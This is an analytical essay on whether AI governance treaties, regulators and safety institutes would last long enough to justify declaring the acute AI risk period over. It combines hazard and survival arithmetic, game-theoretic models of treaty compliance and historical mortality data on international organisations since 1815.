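# Judging whether AI governance institutions will last long enough to keep risk low

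## Why a declaration of safety depends on institutions lasting

AI governance institutions are the treaties, public agencies and research bodies through which governments try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The worst danger is an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI systems. Some researchers expect much of that danger to fall within a limited period, after which the world might become far safer. At some point, somebody will want to declare that period over. If treaties and regulators are keeping the danger low at that time, whether the declaration is true depends on how long they continue to do so.

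### The acute risk period and existential security

The name for that stretch, the acute risk period, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To choose such a future well, people need a stable period in which to build up knowledge and judgement. That period cannot begin until the acute risk period ends, because people facing the threat of an AI catastrophe within decades would be making irreversible decisions in a hurry. The post gives no numerical threshold, but the term evidently means the time during which advanced AI has a high yearly chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe.

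MIRI expected a "risk-mitigating technology" to end the period, and thought it would most likely come from an early general-purpose AI working on a small set of engineering tasks. Treaties do not appear in its main scenario. Some readers took the scenario for MIRI's plan, but a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that it was what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI (2024) quotes a December 2020 update in which Nate Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By 2025, members of MIRI's governance team were proposing a treaty instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one under which states would use the law to halt the dangerous part of AI development.

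The philosopher Toby Ord considers a longer timescale and a wider range of dangers. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. His first goal for humanity is "existential security", a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security* collects his passages on the idea. Ord says people have to get out of immediate danger and set up lasting safeguards so that it does not return. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he compared this to putting out the fires and then installing alarms and sprinklers.

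MIRI's term refers to getting through a bad period. Ord's "stays low" also requires risk to remain low afterwards, and no measurement taken on the day safety is declared can show whether it will.

### Danger removed and danger held down

AI risk could be low for two different reasons. Developers may have learned to build very capable systems that remain safe, or such systems may be as dangerous as ever but enforced limits stop people from building them. Counting catastrophes would not distinguish the two cases, because there would be none in either.

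A model by the economist Li Gan makes the difference exact. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, as

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the most advanced AI, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. The danger of having systems of that capability in use is $h(F)$, and the danger of training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows is $k(F)\dot F$. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

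An agreed pause sets $\dot F$ to zero, which removes the second danger at once. Safety research continues during the pause, so $S$ grows and the first danger shrinks too. If the pause collapses, the knowledge gained still gives protection, but the second danger returns as soon as somebody resumes training. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal level of effort multiplies the hazard by about 0.36, which is a large reduction but far from eliminating it. Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative, but the split between the two sources of safety does not depend on them.

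A safety declaration is a public judgement by a competent body that the acute risk period is over. The declaration is mainly a finding about technology if knowledge has removed the danger, but if limits are containing the danger, it is a forecast that they will last as long as the underlying danger does. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers "no AI-related incidents" as a condition for relaxing a treaty, but objects that safety under restrictions is weak evidence of safety without them. He also examined nine existing agreements on arms and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement because its goal had been met, so a body that wanted to make such a declaration would have little precedent to follow.

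The two situations are less distinct than this suggests. A method for building safe systems protects the world only if everyone capable of building dangerous ones adopts it. Scher and colleagues hold that a single developer of superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks), anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone. Unless the technology itself can stop a careless developer, institutions must, and a declaration of safety again depends on a forecast of how long they will last. I therefore expect purely technical declarations to be rare.

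An official statement that the danger has passed can also weaken the inspections that keep the danger low. Governments pay for inspectors because they believe the danger is real, so the statement gives a finance ministry a good reason to cut them.

### What would have to last

A declaration of safety depends on institutions continuing to provide protection, and their legal existence is only one condition for that. An institution can close, or stay open and stop doing its job. It can keep doing its job for a membership that no longer includes the states that matter. It can also do everything its founders asked and have no effect because the world has changed.

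The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can survive legally without being effective. By Finke's count, it has 189 parties and none has ever used its withdrawal clause, so it would score perfectly in a study of legal survival. But Ord told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme for many years after signing, and that the convention's whole budget is about that of an average McDonald's restaurant. He added that biological weapons are harder to check for than nuclear ones, so neglect is only part of the problem.

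An international AI agreement could fail to keep risk low if one leading state left, even if nearly two hundred others stayed in. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under an agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

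An institution can become less effective even if no one leaves it. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would forbid training runs using more than $10^{24}$ computing operations in total. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run just under the limit after five years could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. An institution could therefore enforce an unchanged limit perfectly and still fail, which is why their treaty restricts some research as well as computation.

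Three kinds of institution matter most, and each has a different weak point. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and it needs several governments to keep supporting it. A regulator is a national agency with legal power to license, inspect or forbid, and it needs the support of its legislature and courts. A safety institute is a government research body that tests AI systems and advises on them, usually without power to forbid anything, and it may depend on little more than the goodwill of one ministry.

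Changes of leadership, economic crises and geopolitical shifts could all weaken AI governance institutions, and Finke's analysis suggests how each might affect an AI treaty. He assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which a new leader may care about less than the one who signed. He also assumes that the signatories expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth, so restraint would look like a greater sacrifice in a slump. Finally, he imagines a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to draw level with the leading members, which would give them a reason to leave. One shock can easily cause another, which matters for any calculation about a whole system of institutions. For example, a slump might topple a government, and its successor might quarrel with a treaty partner.

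### Hazard, survival and censoring

Statisticians describe how long things last with a hazard rate. For an institution, this is the chance that it ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. Gan uses the same concept for catastrophes. In his example, a 1% risk each month adds up to about 11% over a year.

The survival probability is the chance that the institution still exists after a stated number of years. If the hazard rate is a constant 2% a year, the institution has a 98% chance of surviving each year, so its chance of surviving ten years is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. Its chance of surviving thirty years is about 55%. The same arithmetic gives the following figures for other rates.

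| Constant yearly hazard | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

An institution with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has about a 98% chance of lasting five years, compared with about 90% if the annual hazard is 2%. Over thirty years, those chances fall to about 86% and 55%. To have a 90% chance of lasting thirty years, an institution needs an annual hazard of about 0.35%. Historical records are needed to judge whether real institutions come close to that.

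Those records need careful reading because many institutions have not ended yet. Suppose a researcher follows ten agencies for 25 years. Four close, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and six are still running when the study stops. That is four closures in 200 agency-years (50 from the closed agencies and 150 from the others), a hazard of 2% a year. Counting only the closed agencies, which lasted 12.5 years on average, would give 8% because it leaves out the six survivors. How much longer those six will last is unknown, so their data are called censored. For AI bodies only a few years old, almost all the data are censored.

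The constant rate is a simplification too. Institutions may become more or less likely to fail as they age, and in Gan's model an AI pause becomes more likely to fail. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that cheats can reach the frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to notice and respond. In his example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, until at month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the cooperation is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens at month 31.8. These dates rest on assumed national payoffs and a single calibration, and an agreement that also capped chip production would presumably slow the process. Still, a hazard rate taken from long-established organisations could be too low for such a pause.

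### How long is long enough

People most often say the institutions must last until safe systems can be built, but they disagree widely about how many years that means. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. This requires eleven years of cooperation, the last five under a full pause. Finke recommends giving a new organisation five years, with a possible extension of two, to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Meeting those conditions could take longer. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They think five years might cut the risk substantially but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard the technical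 problem is. One condition they suggest for lifting the limits is a research field with a years-long record of solving such problems.

Safety may need more time than politics allows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses by a leading developer. In one scenario, the developer needs 35.5 months of safety learning before it can resume development below a set level of risk, but its lead over its rival allows only 12 months.

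Another answer is that the limits should last until defences exist, such as hardened computer networks or protection against engineered diseases. The limits could then be lifted even if some AI systems remained dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where the defender wins in the end, AI may for a time be able to attack systems that nobody has yet hardened. The researchers think defences can shorten the time the limits are needed but are a poor basis for lifting the limits altogether.

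The last answer is that the limits should never lapse. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre's case for never developing certain levels of AI, and Ord wants institutions under which humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe. Over enough time, a constant risk of failure, however small, makes failure almost certain. Ord's arithmetic is about catastrophes, but it applies to the limits too. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never failing would be better than 90%. *what is existential security* adds that a steady risk would also do, provided it was low enough for the time available. No single treaty is likely to last forever, so a permanent limit would need either a risk of failure that keeps falling or successors that take over before the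 protection lapses.

How much a lapse would matter depends on the breakout time. This is how long a state would need to build what the limits forbade after abandoning them. If governments can put a new agreement in place within that time, the old one does not have to last for as long as risk must stay low. Scher and colleagues propose leaving existing AI chips in use under monitoring, and concede that a state might then break out quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more.

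## What theory predicts about which institutions last

A failed agreement does less harm if governments can replace it before anyone breaks out. Whether they can depends on how hard such agreements are to build and how easily they collapse, and theorists of international relations have argued about both for decades. In *Death of international organizations*, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) sorts their answers into four accounts, three of which imply that institutions should usually last. She found no concrete hypothesis in any of the four about when or why an organisation dies, so anyone who wants testable predictions has to derive them from each account's reasoning.

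### Power, with a delay

Realists reason that because no authority stands above states, each state has to secure its own survival and so watches how its power compares with its rivals'. The strongest states create institutions for their own purposes, so institutions "largely mirror the distribution of power" (Mearsheimer 1994, *The False Promise of International Institutions*). When power or interests shift, institutions should change too, though they may lag because decisions take effort and governments don't continually reassess their interests. On this account, an AI treaty between the United States and China would last until some time after one of them could do clearly better without it.

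Mearsheimer's example was NATO, the Western military alliance. He argued that with the Soviet Union gone, NATO had to either disappear or rebuild itself around the new balance of power. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, pointed out that Mearsheimer had made a bolder forecast in 1990, that NATO might disintegrate and the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 both were taking in new members. The political scientist John Ruggie added that American policymakers after 1945 had institutional aims as well as an interest in the balance of power, and that realists of the day opposed them.

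The failed forecast about NATO counts against simple realism, but a single alliance is limited evidence. Scholars have written a great deal about why NATO survived, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that they rarely compare it with alliances that dissolved once the threat passed.

### Cheaper to keep than to build

The political scientist Robert Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, also assumed that states are self-interested, but he expected institutions to outlive the balance of power that produced them. In his account, known as rational institutionalism, agreements are hard to negotiate when governments are unsure of each other's intentions. Once an agreement exists, officials meet, get to know their counterparts and learn what the other side is likely to do, and this information becomes more valuable with use. The resources spent building the institution also can't be recovered. Governments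 will replace it only if the alternative is better by enough to justify discarding what they have, so they may keep an institution that all of them would have designed differently.

Keohane borrowed a model of cooperation among large firms from the economist Oliver Williamson. In this model, cooperation is stable at either a high or a low level, and rising to the high level takes far better circumstances than staying there. An AI treaty could therefore outlast the alarm that produced it. But if it collapsed, circumstances that had been just good enough to sustain it would not be good enough to rebuild it. A body weighing a safety declaration should be wary of assuming that governments could quickly replace a lost treaty.

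States also deal with each other on many subjects at once. In Keohane's example, a government would like to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with import quotas, but it hesitates because it wants foreign markets to stay open to its semiconductors. He put little faith in formal retaliation, which members of the world trade agreement of the time had used only once, and ineffectively. Reputation matters more in his account, because a government that breaks its promises will find later agreements harder to get.

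### Habit and self-preservation

Constructivists argue that institutions last because officials who follow a rule for long enough come to take it for granted, and questioning it becomes disruptive. An AI treaty would gain little from this at first, because its inspections and reports would be new and opponents would still be contesting the need for them.

Organisational theorists explain why organisations last by pointing to staff who want to protect their jobs and budgets. When an organisation's main task is finished, its staff look for another, a process that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's sources call "infinite goal succession". This is a good reason to expect the organisation to survive, but little reason to expect it to keep providing the same protection. A safety institute that lost access to the most advanced AI systems, for example, could survive by running training courses for civil servants.

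Rational institutionalism, constructivism and organisational theory all give some reason to expect formal organisations to outlast informal understandings. A secretariat costs more to set up than an informal understanding, does more monitoring and has employees who will resist its closure. By that reasoning, a treaty with its own inspectorate should last longer than a joint statement by heads of government.

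### When compliance pays

Keohane compared relations between states to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the rounds continue indefinitely, restraint can be the better choice, because cheating now puts later cooperation at risk.

Suppose a state that complies with an AI agreement receives $R$ each year, while one that secretly cheats receives a larger amount, $T$. Inspectors discover cheating with probability $q$ each year. Discovery ends the agreement for good, and the state then receives $P$ a year, which is less than $R$. The state values next year's payoff at $\delta$ times this year's, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient government. Complying for ever is worth

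$$R+\delta R+\delta^2 R+\dots=\frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

Let $V$ be the value of cheating until inspectors discover it. The cheat collects $T$ this year. From next year it receives $P$ for ever if inspectors have caught it, and otherwise it faces the same prospects again:

$$V=T+\delta\left[q\,\frac{P}{1-\delta}+(1-q)V\right]$$

Collecting the terms in $V$ gives

$$V=\frac{T+\delta qP/(1-\delta)}{1-\delta(1-q)}$$

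Compliance pays when $R/(1-\delta)$ is at least as large as $V$. Clearing the fractions turns this into $R(1-\delta+\delta q)\ge(1-\delta)T+\delta qP$, which rearranges to

$$\delta q(R-P)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)(T-R)$$

The left-hand side is the yearly loss from collapse multiplied by the chance of discovery, and the right-hand side is the extra gain from cheating. The weights reflect how much the government cares about the future. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat for one year and then stop.

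With $R=3$, $P=1$ and $\delta=0.9$, a prize of $T=5$ requires $q$ to be at least 0.11, so inspectors can deter cheating if they have a one-in-nine chance of catching it each year. A prize of 20 requires $q$ to be at least 0.94, and if the prize is above 21, even certain discovery does not deter cheating.

Changes of leadership, slumps and shifts in power each affect a different term. A leader who does not care what happens after leaving office, and who has a one-in-nine chance of leaving each year, has a $\delta$ of 0.8 instead of 0.9. A slump that makes restraint more painful lowers $R$. A state that has grown stronger expects a higher $P$ if the agreement collapses and an open race follows.

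| Case | Lowest $q$ that deters cheating | Largest $T$ that inspection can deter |
|---|---|---|
| $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$, $\delta=0.9$ | 0.11 | 21 |
| Larger prize: $T=20$ | 0.94 | 21 |
| Leader with a short horizon: $\delta=0.8$ | 0.25 | 11 |
| Slump: $R=2$ | 0.33 | 11 |
| Stronger position in a race: $P=2$ | 0.22 | 12 |

The payoffs are invented, so only the pattern matters. Two shocks together do more harm than either alone. For example, a slump under a leader with a short horizon raises the necessary $q$ to 0.75.

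The payoff from cheating on an AI agreement would probably grow as chips and algorithms improve. If $T$ began at 5 and grew by 20% a year, it would pass 21 after eight years, and the threat of collapse alone could then no longer hold the agreement together, however good the inspections. The agreement could fail sooner if both governments can foresee the year in which it will end, because neither would have any later cooperation to lose by cheating the year before. Knowing that, neither would have a reason to comply in the year before that, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date weakens this argument, because the governments would still have possible future cooperation to protect. A treaty that also restricted chip production and research could slow the growth of $T$, which is a better remedy than ever more inspection.

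### Threats that nobody would carry out

The calculation assumes that cooperation collapses automatically once a breach is discovered. The economist Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, doubts that it would. If every state threatens to stop cooperating forever after one breach, patient states can sustain cooperation in groups of any size. But after a breach, all of them would do better to forgive it and start again, and each knows this beforehand, so the threat is not credible. Barrett therefore requires that the states responsible for punishing a cheat prefer, as a group, to carry out the punishment.

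He gives each country a cost $c$ for cooperating. Every country that cooperates, itself included, is worth $d$ to a cooperating country and $b$ to one that does not cooperate. Full cooperation among $N$ countries then holds only if

$$N\le\frac{b+c}{d}$$

With $b=d=3$ and $c=4$, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation, even though five countries would gain 11 each if they all cooperated. In a related version, where countries first decide whether to sign, two sign and gain 2 each, while the three outsiders gain 6 each. The widest agreements hold where countries gain least from them. With $b=d=1$ and $c=149$, as many as 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of 1.

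Barrett assumes that everyone can see every breach and that states are extremely patient, so better inspection would not remove this obstacle. In his model, two countries can always cooperate. This favours an agreement between two leading AI powers as long as nobody else can build the technology.

Barrett's point about credibility raises a problem for an AI treaty whose only penalty is its own collapse. To punish a cheat, the other members would have to resume the race they had signed the treaty to escape, and they might well prefer to overlook the breach. A penalty that harms the punishers less would be more believable. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change has no such mechanism against free riders.

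### When one breach wins for good

Both models also assume that if one state cheats, the others can still punish it. Keohane's footnotes acknowledge that reputation restrains a government only if its actions are not secret and others can still retaliate, and that sudden violence can end the game early. Mearsheimer borrows the political scientist Charles Lipson's phrase "special peril of defection" to describe military affairs, where a state that cheats may gain enough advantage to inflict a decisive defeat.

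Suppose a breach has a probability $w$ of giving the cheat a permanent lead worth $W$ a year, whatever the inspectors find. The average payoff after discovery then changes from $P$ to $(1-w)P+wW$. With $P=1$ and $W=20$, this average reaches 3, the value of $R$, when $w$ is about 11%. At that point, discovery no longer leaves the cheat worse off on average. The left-hand side of the condition falls to zero, so even inspectors who catch every breach would not deter cheating.

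Keohane and Martin reply to realists that institutions can help with security too, because states with good information don't have to assume the worst about each other. For AI, states would need that information while they could still stop a rival's project or catch up. Even prompt discovery helps little if the breakout time is very short.

### Whether the prize is real

Cheating may endanger the state that cheats. If a secret project would bring a state a gain of 20 but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would inflict a loss of 150 on that state, the expected payoff from cheating is only 5, and an inspectorate with a $q$ of 0.11 is again sufficient. If the expected loss from disaster is 17 or more, $T$ falls to $R$ or below and the state has no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

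Barrett describes something close to this in the ozone case. A ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to make the ban attractive to poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries that had not signed.

The reply has force for AI, but it depends on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated sees a prize of 20, whatever the true odds. Fear restrains both sides only if both share it, and a government that fears its rival's secret project more than its own may speed up. Safety research that makes powerful systems less likely to escape control also raises $T$, because it makes a secret project less dangerous to the country that runs it. An official statement that the acute risk period is over could also raise $T$ by convincing governments that the prize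 has become safer to take.

### Agencies built by people who expect to lose

National regulators face a different threat, because opponents who may want to disable them can win the next election. The political scientist Terry Moe, in *The politics of bureaucratic structure* (1989), calls this political uncertainty and traces much of the design of American agencies to it. A group in power knows that its opponents may later control the agency it creates. It can protect the agency by writing detailed rules into law, which leaves later politicians less room to redirect it.

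The struggle continues after the law passes. Opponents look for chances to impose structures that hinder the agency and expose it to outside control, while the president tries to bring it into line with broader priorities. Career staff pursue their own interests. Even so, the original choices about structure normally last longest and matter most.

Moe's reasoning implies that making an institution more durable can make it less adaptable. A legislature that feared a hostile successor could fix an AI regulator's computing threshold in statute. The threshold would then be hard to repeal but equally hard to update, even as better algorithms made it meaningless. A party confident of staying in office would have less reason to restrict the regulator, but its flexible agency would be easier to capture if the party lost power.

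Moe later argued more broadly, in *Power and Political Institutions*, that rational-choice theory explains institutions through voluntary exchange and mutual gain and treats power as peripheral. If he is right, an institution may survive because those it harms are too weak to end it. Its prospects then depend on those who benefit from it staying strong, which is close to the realist view.

### Predictions that records can test

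If realists are right, institutions should end in clusters after wars and large shifts in power, allowing for some delay. If Keohane is right, most should survive those shifts in altered form. His account also implies that the hazard rate should fall with age, as sunk costs, expertise and habit accumulate. Realism gives no such reason to expect a decline. If the hazard rate does fall with age, an AI body that has lasted three years is more likely to end in the next year than one that has lasted forty.

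The repeated game implies that how long an institution lasts depends on its subject, because the gain from cheating differs so much between subjects. Organisations that harmonise postal rates should outlast those that limit weapons. AI bodies resemble both kinds, since writing test methods is technical work and forbidding a training run is much closer to arms control.

The theories disagree about size. In Barrett's model, small groups do better wherever cooperation is demanding. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a large and varied membership could help an organisation survive a crisis, because it brings more resources and makes it more likely that some members still need the organisation. Both could be right if large organisations last longer but require less of their members.

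If short horizons and economic pain work as the condition implies, countries should withdraw from treaties more often after changes of leader and during slumps. National agencies whose founders shielded them from political control should survive changes of government more often than agencies that answer directly to a president or minister.

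## Survival records of international organisations since 1815

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled the records needed to check the predictions of realism and of Keohane's account. She listed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ended by 2015.

The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, with 22% ending in their first decade and 51% in their first two. This average leaves out the 343 organisations that were still running, so it understates how long a new organisation can expect to last. Eleven of the 24 founded before 1900 were still running in 2015. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, allowed for the survivors in a sample of 150 organisations and estimated a median lifetime of about 65 years.

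Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. This excludes many of the arrangements that might govern AI, such as an agreement between just the United States and China or an informal network of safety institutes. It also excludes bodies created by other international organisations. Earlier research that she cites found that these bodies died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992, so an AI panel created by the United Nations might be at more risk than her figures suggest.

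### Five ways of ending

| Way of ending | What happens | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | A new body formally takes over some or all functions | 61 | 28% | International Refugee Organization, 1952 |
| Dissolution | The members agree to close it | 58 | 27% | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| Disuse | It shows no activity for more than ten years | 48 | 22% | Conference of Independent African States, after 1963 |
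| Merger or absorption | It joins with another body or becomes part of one | 40 | 19% | Two European space organisations, 1975 |
| Expiry | Its founding treaty runs out | 4 | 2% | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

The cause of another six endings is unknown, and the published counts add up to 217 rather than 218. A change of name does not count as an ending.

If organisations that merged or passed their work to a successor count as survivors, 110 of the 561 ended, or 20% instead of 39%. In *To reform or to replace?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier (2024) count some 60 organisations that a legal successor directly replaced in the past century, although Keohane expected governments to adapt the institutions they had. Governments may replace an organisation because starting again lets them get round members who would veto a reform. Consistent with this, Debre and Dijkstra found that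 organisations whose members voted less alike at the United Nations were more likely to be replaced.

Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2024), in *Governance abhors a Vacuum*, examined 26 major international organisations that had ended and found that other bodies had inherited legal arrangements and assets from 21 of them. This is encouraging for international cooperation in general, but less so for protection against a catastrophe, because the inheritance can come late. A small secretariat for standardising drug names, founded in 1902, stopped work during the First World War, and the World Health Organization took over its functions only after 1948. The world could manage without standard drug names for a few decades, but a gap in AI controls would have to be shorter than the breakout time.

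Researchers code the end of the League of Nations differently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats it as a succession, because the United Nations formally took over several of the League's functions in 1946, while Debre and Dijkstra treat it as a death. Either choice is defensible, but the League had failed to prevent the Second World War before the United Nations existed, and neither dataset records whether the protection an organisation provided continued without a break.

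### Good decades and bad ones

The next table gives yearly rates converted from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's ten-year figures, assuming the risk was constant within each decade. These rates include successions and mergers.

| Decade | Share of organisations lost | Approximate yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1910s | 19% | 2.1% |
| 1920s | 18% | 2.0% |
| 1930s | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% |
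| 1950s | 18% | 1.9% |
| 1960s | 16% | 1.7% |
| 1970s | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 18% | 1.9% |
| 2000s | 8% | 0.8% |

International organisations have tended to die in clusters, as realists would expect. Losses rose around the two world wars and the Great Depression, and again when the Cold War ended. They were also concentrated in the regions undergoing upheaval. Europe lost 78% of its regional organisations in the 1930s and 67% in the 1940s, while Africa lost 50% in the 1950s and 60% in the 1960s, during decolonisation. Still, about seven in ten organisations worldwide survived the 1940s, more than simple realism predicts.

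An international organisation has a 90% chance of lasting thirty years if its yearly risk of ending is 0.35%. In every decade since 1900, organisations ended at a higher rate than that. If half of those that ended in the 1980s left a successor, as in the record as a whole, about 0.26% a year ended without one, which would be low enough. The same adjustment gives nearly 1% a year for the 1990s.

The choice of period matters about as much as the choice of definition. An organisation facing the death rates of the 1920s, 1930s and 1940s in turn would have had a 43% chance of lasting the thirty years, compared with 72% at the rates of the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. A forecaster in 1985 would have had little reason to expect the death rate in the 1990s to be more than three times that of the 1980s.

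### What raises or lowers the risk

To find out which organisations were most at risk, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical research. It writes the hazard of an organisation of age $t$ as

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline hazard that can rise or fall with age in any way. The $x$ terms are the organisation's features, such as its number of members or whether it deals with security. Each time an organisation ends, the method compares its features with those of the organisations still running at the same age. Repeating this for every ending gives the $\beta$ coefficients. An organisation still running in 2015 is included in every comparison up to its age in that year, so the method can use its censored record without guessing when it will end.

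A feature with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the hazard by $e^\beta$. For example, technical bodies have a coefficient of −0.507, and $e^{-0.507}$ is about 0.60, so their hazard is about 40% lower than that of otherwise similar economic organisations. The model is called proportional because it assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every age.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni ran the model twice, first counting every ending and then treating successions and mergers as survival. The multiples below follow from her coefficients.

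| Feature | Hazard multiple, all endings | Hazard multiple, succession and merger as survival |
|---|---|---|
| Security body, compared with economic | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Technical or scientific body, compared with economic | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Social body, compared with economic | 0.73 (weak evidence) | 0.51 |
| Twenty additional members | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| European body, compared with global | 7.2 | 2.3 (not significant) |
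| African body, compared with global | 6.4 | 1.4 (not significant) |

Security bodies have about 2.2 times technical bodies' hazard of ending when every ending counts, and 3.8 times when succession and merger count as survival. The gap widens because technical organisations often close in peacetime when governments want to reorganise their work, which then continues elsewhere, while security organisations are more likely to lose their reason for existing. A security body can end when relations between great powers improve, as well as when those relations worsen. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led alliance against communism, which lost its purpose once the United States and China drew closer.

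The regional figures are less reliable than they look. Most of the difference disappears when succession and merger count as survival, which suggests that many regional bodies were reorganised rather than abandoned. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that organisations open to all states last longer, but the coefficients for restricted membership in her model are strongly negative, which alone would imply a lower risk of ending. The model has trouble separating openness from region because nearly all open organisations are global and regional ones usually restrict who can join, so the "seven times" figure for Europe should not be read as the effect of being European.

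### Through two world wars

The First World War is a simpler comparison because it hit every organisation at once. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 16 as casualties because they ended during the war or within ten years of the peace settlement.

| Organisations in 1914 | Number | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 19 | 2 (11%) |
| Social | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Economic | 10 | 6 (60%) |
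| Security | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Global | 25 | 4 (16%) |
| European | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Open membership | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Restricted membership | 23 | 12 (52%) |

Two security bodies are far too few to establish a rate, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that percentages based on such small numbers are hardly reliable. The contrast between 11% of technical bodies and 60% of economic ones is better supported. Of the 31 survivors, 18 also survived the Second World War and 14 still exist, including the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, whose work is useful and has little effect on who holds power.

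Even technical organisations could be drawn into politics. A conference for standardising European railways, founded in 1882, formally survived the First World War and gained members. But because armies moved by rail, France and Germany fought for control of the conference. It was practically deadlocked after 1914, though it did not dissolve until 1938.

The commission that kept the Danube open to shipping had unusual powers for an international body. It collected tolls, borrowed on private markets and issued binding rules without its members' approval. These powers helped it survive a near-bankruptcy during the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, but they could not save it once it lost the support of whoever controlled the river. After the First World War, the victors kept the commission but changed its membership. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that Germany stopped cooperating in 1936 and declared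 the commission dissolved in 1940. In 1948 the Soviet Union, which by then controlled the votes of all but one of the countries along the river, rejected Western proposals to revive it. A similar commission survived on the Rhine, which had remained under Western control.

### Newness, size and staff

International organisations' risk of dying falls as they age, as Keohane's account implies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the risk was highest in their first thirty years and levelled off at around fifty. Debre and Dijkstra found a similar pattern, with the risk levelling off somewhat at about forty. Young organisations did particularly badly in the Second World War, and 55% of those under ten years old ended between 1939 and 1949. But age made no visible difference in the First World War. The organisations that ended had been 22 years old on average in 1914, and those that survived had been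 23.

The average hazard can fall with age even if no individual organisation becomes safer, because the fragile ones die sooner. Suppose half of all new organisations have a constant 4% yearly hazard and half have a constant 0.5%. Their average hazard starts at 2.25%. After thirty years the fragile ones make up only a quarter of the survivors, and the average has fallen to 1.4%. After fifty years it is 1%. The mortality records fit both this explanation and Keohane's, in which organisations also become sturdier as they age. An AI agency's survival to ten years would therefore be evidence that it was sturdy from the start, but the records don't show whether those years also made it sturdier.

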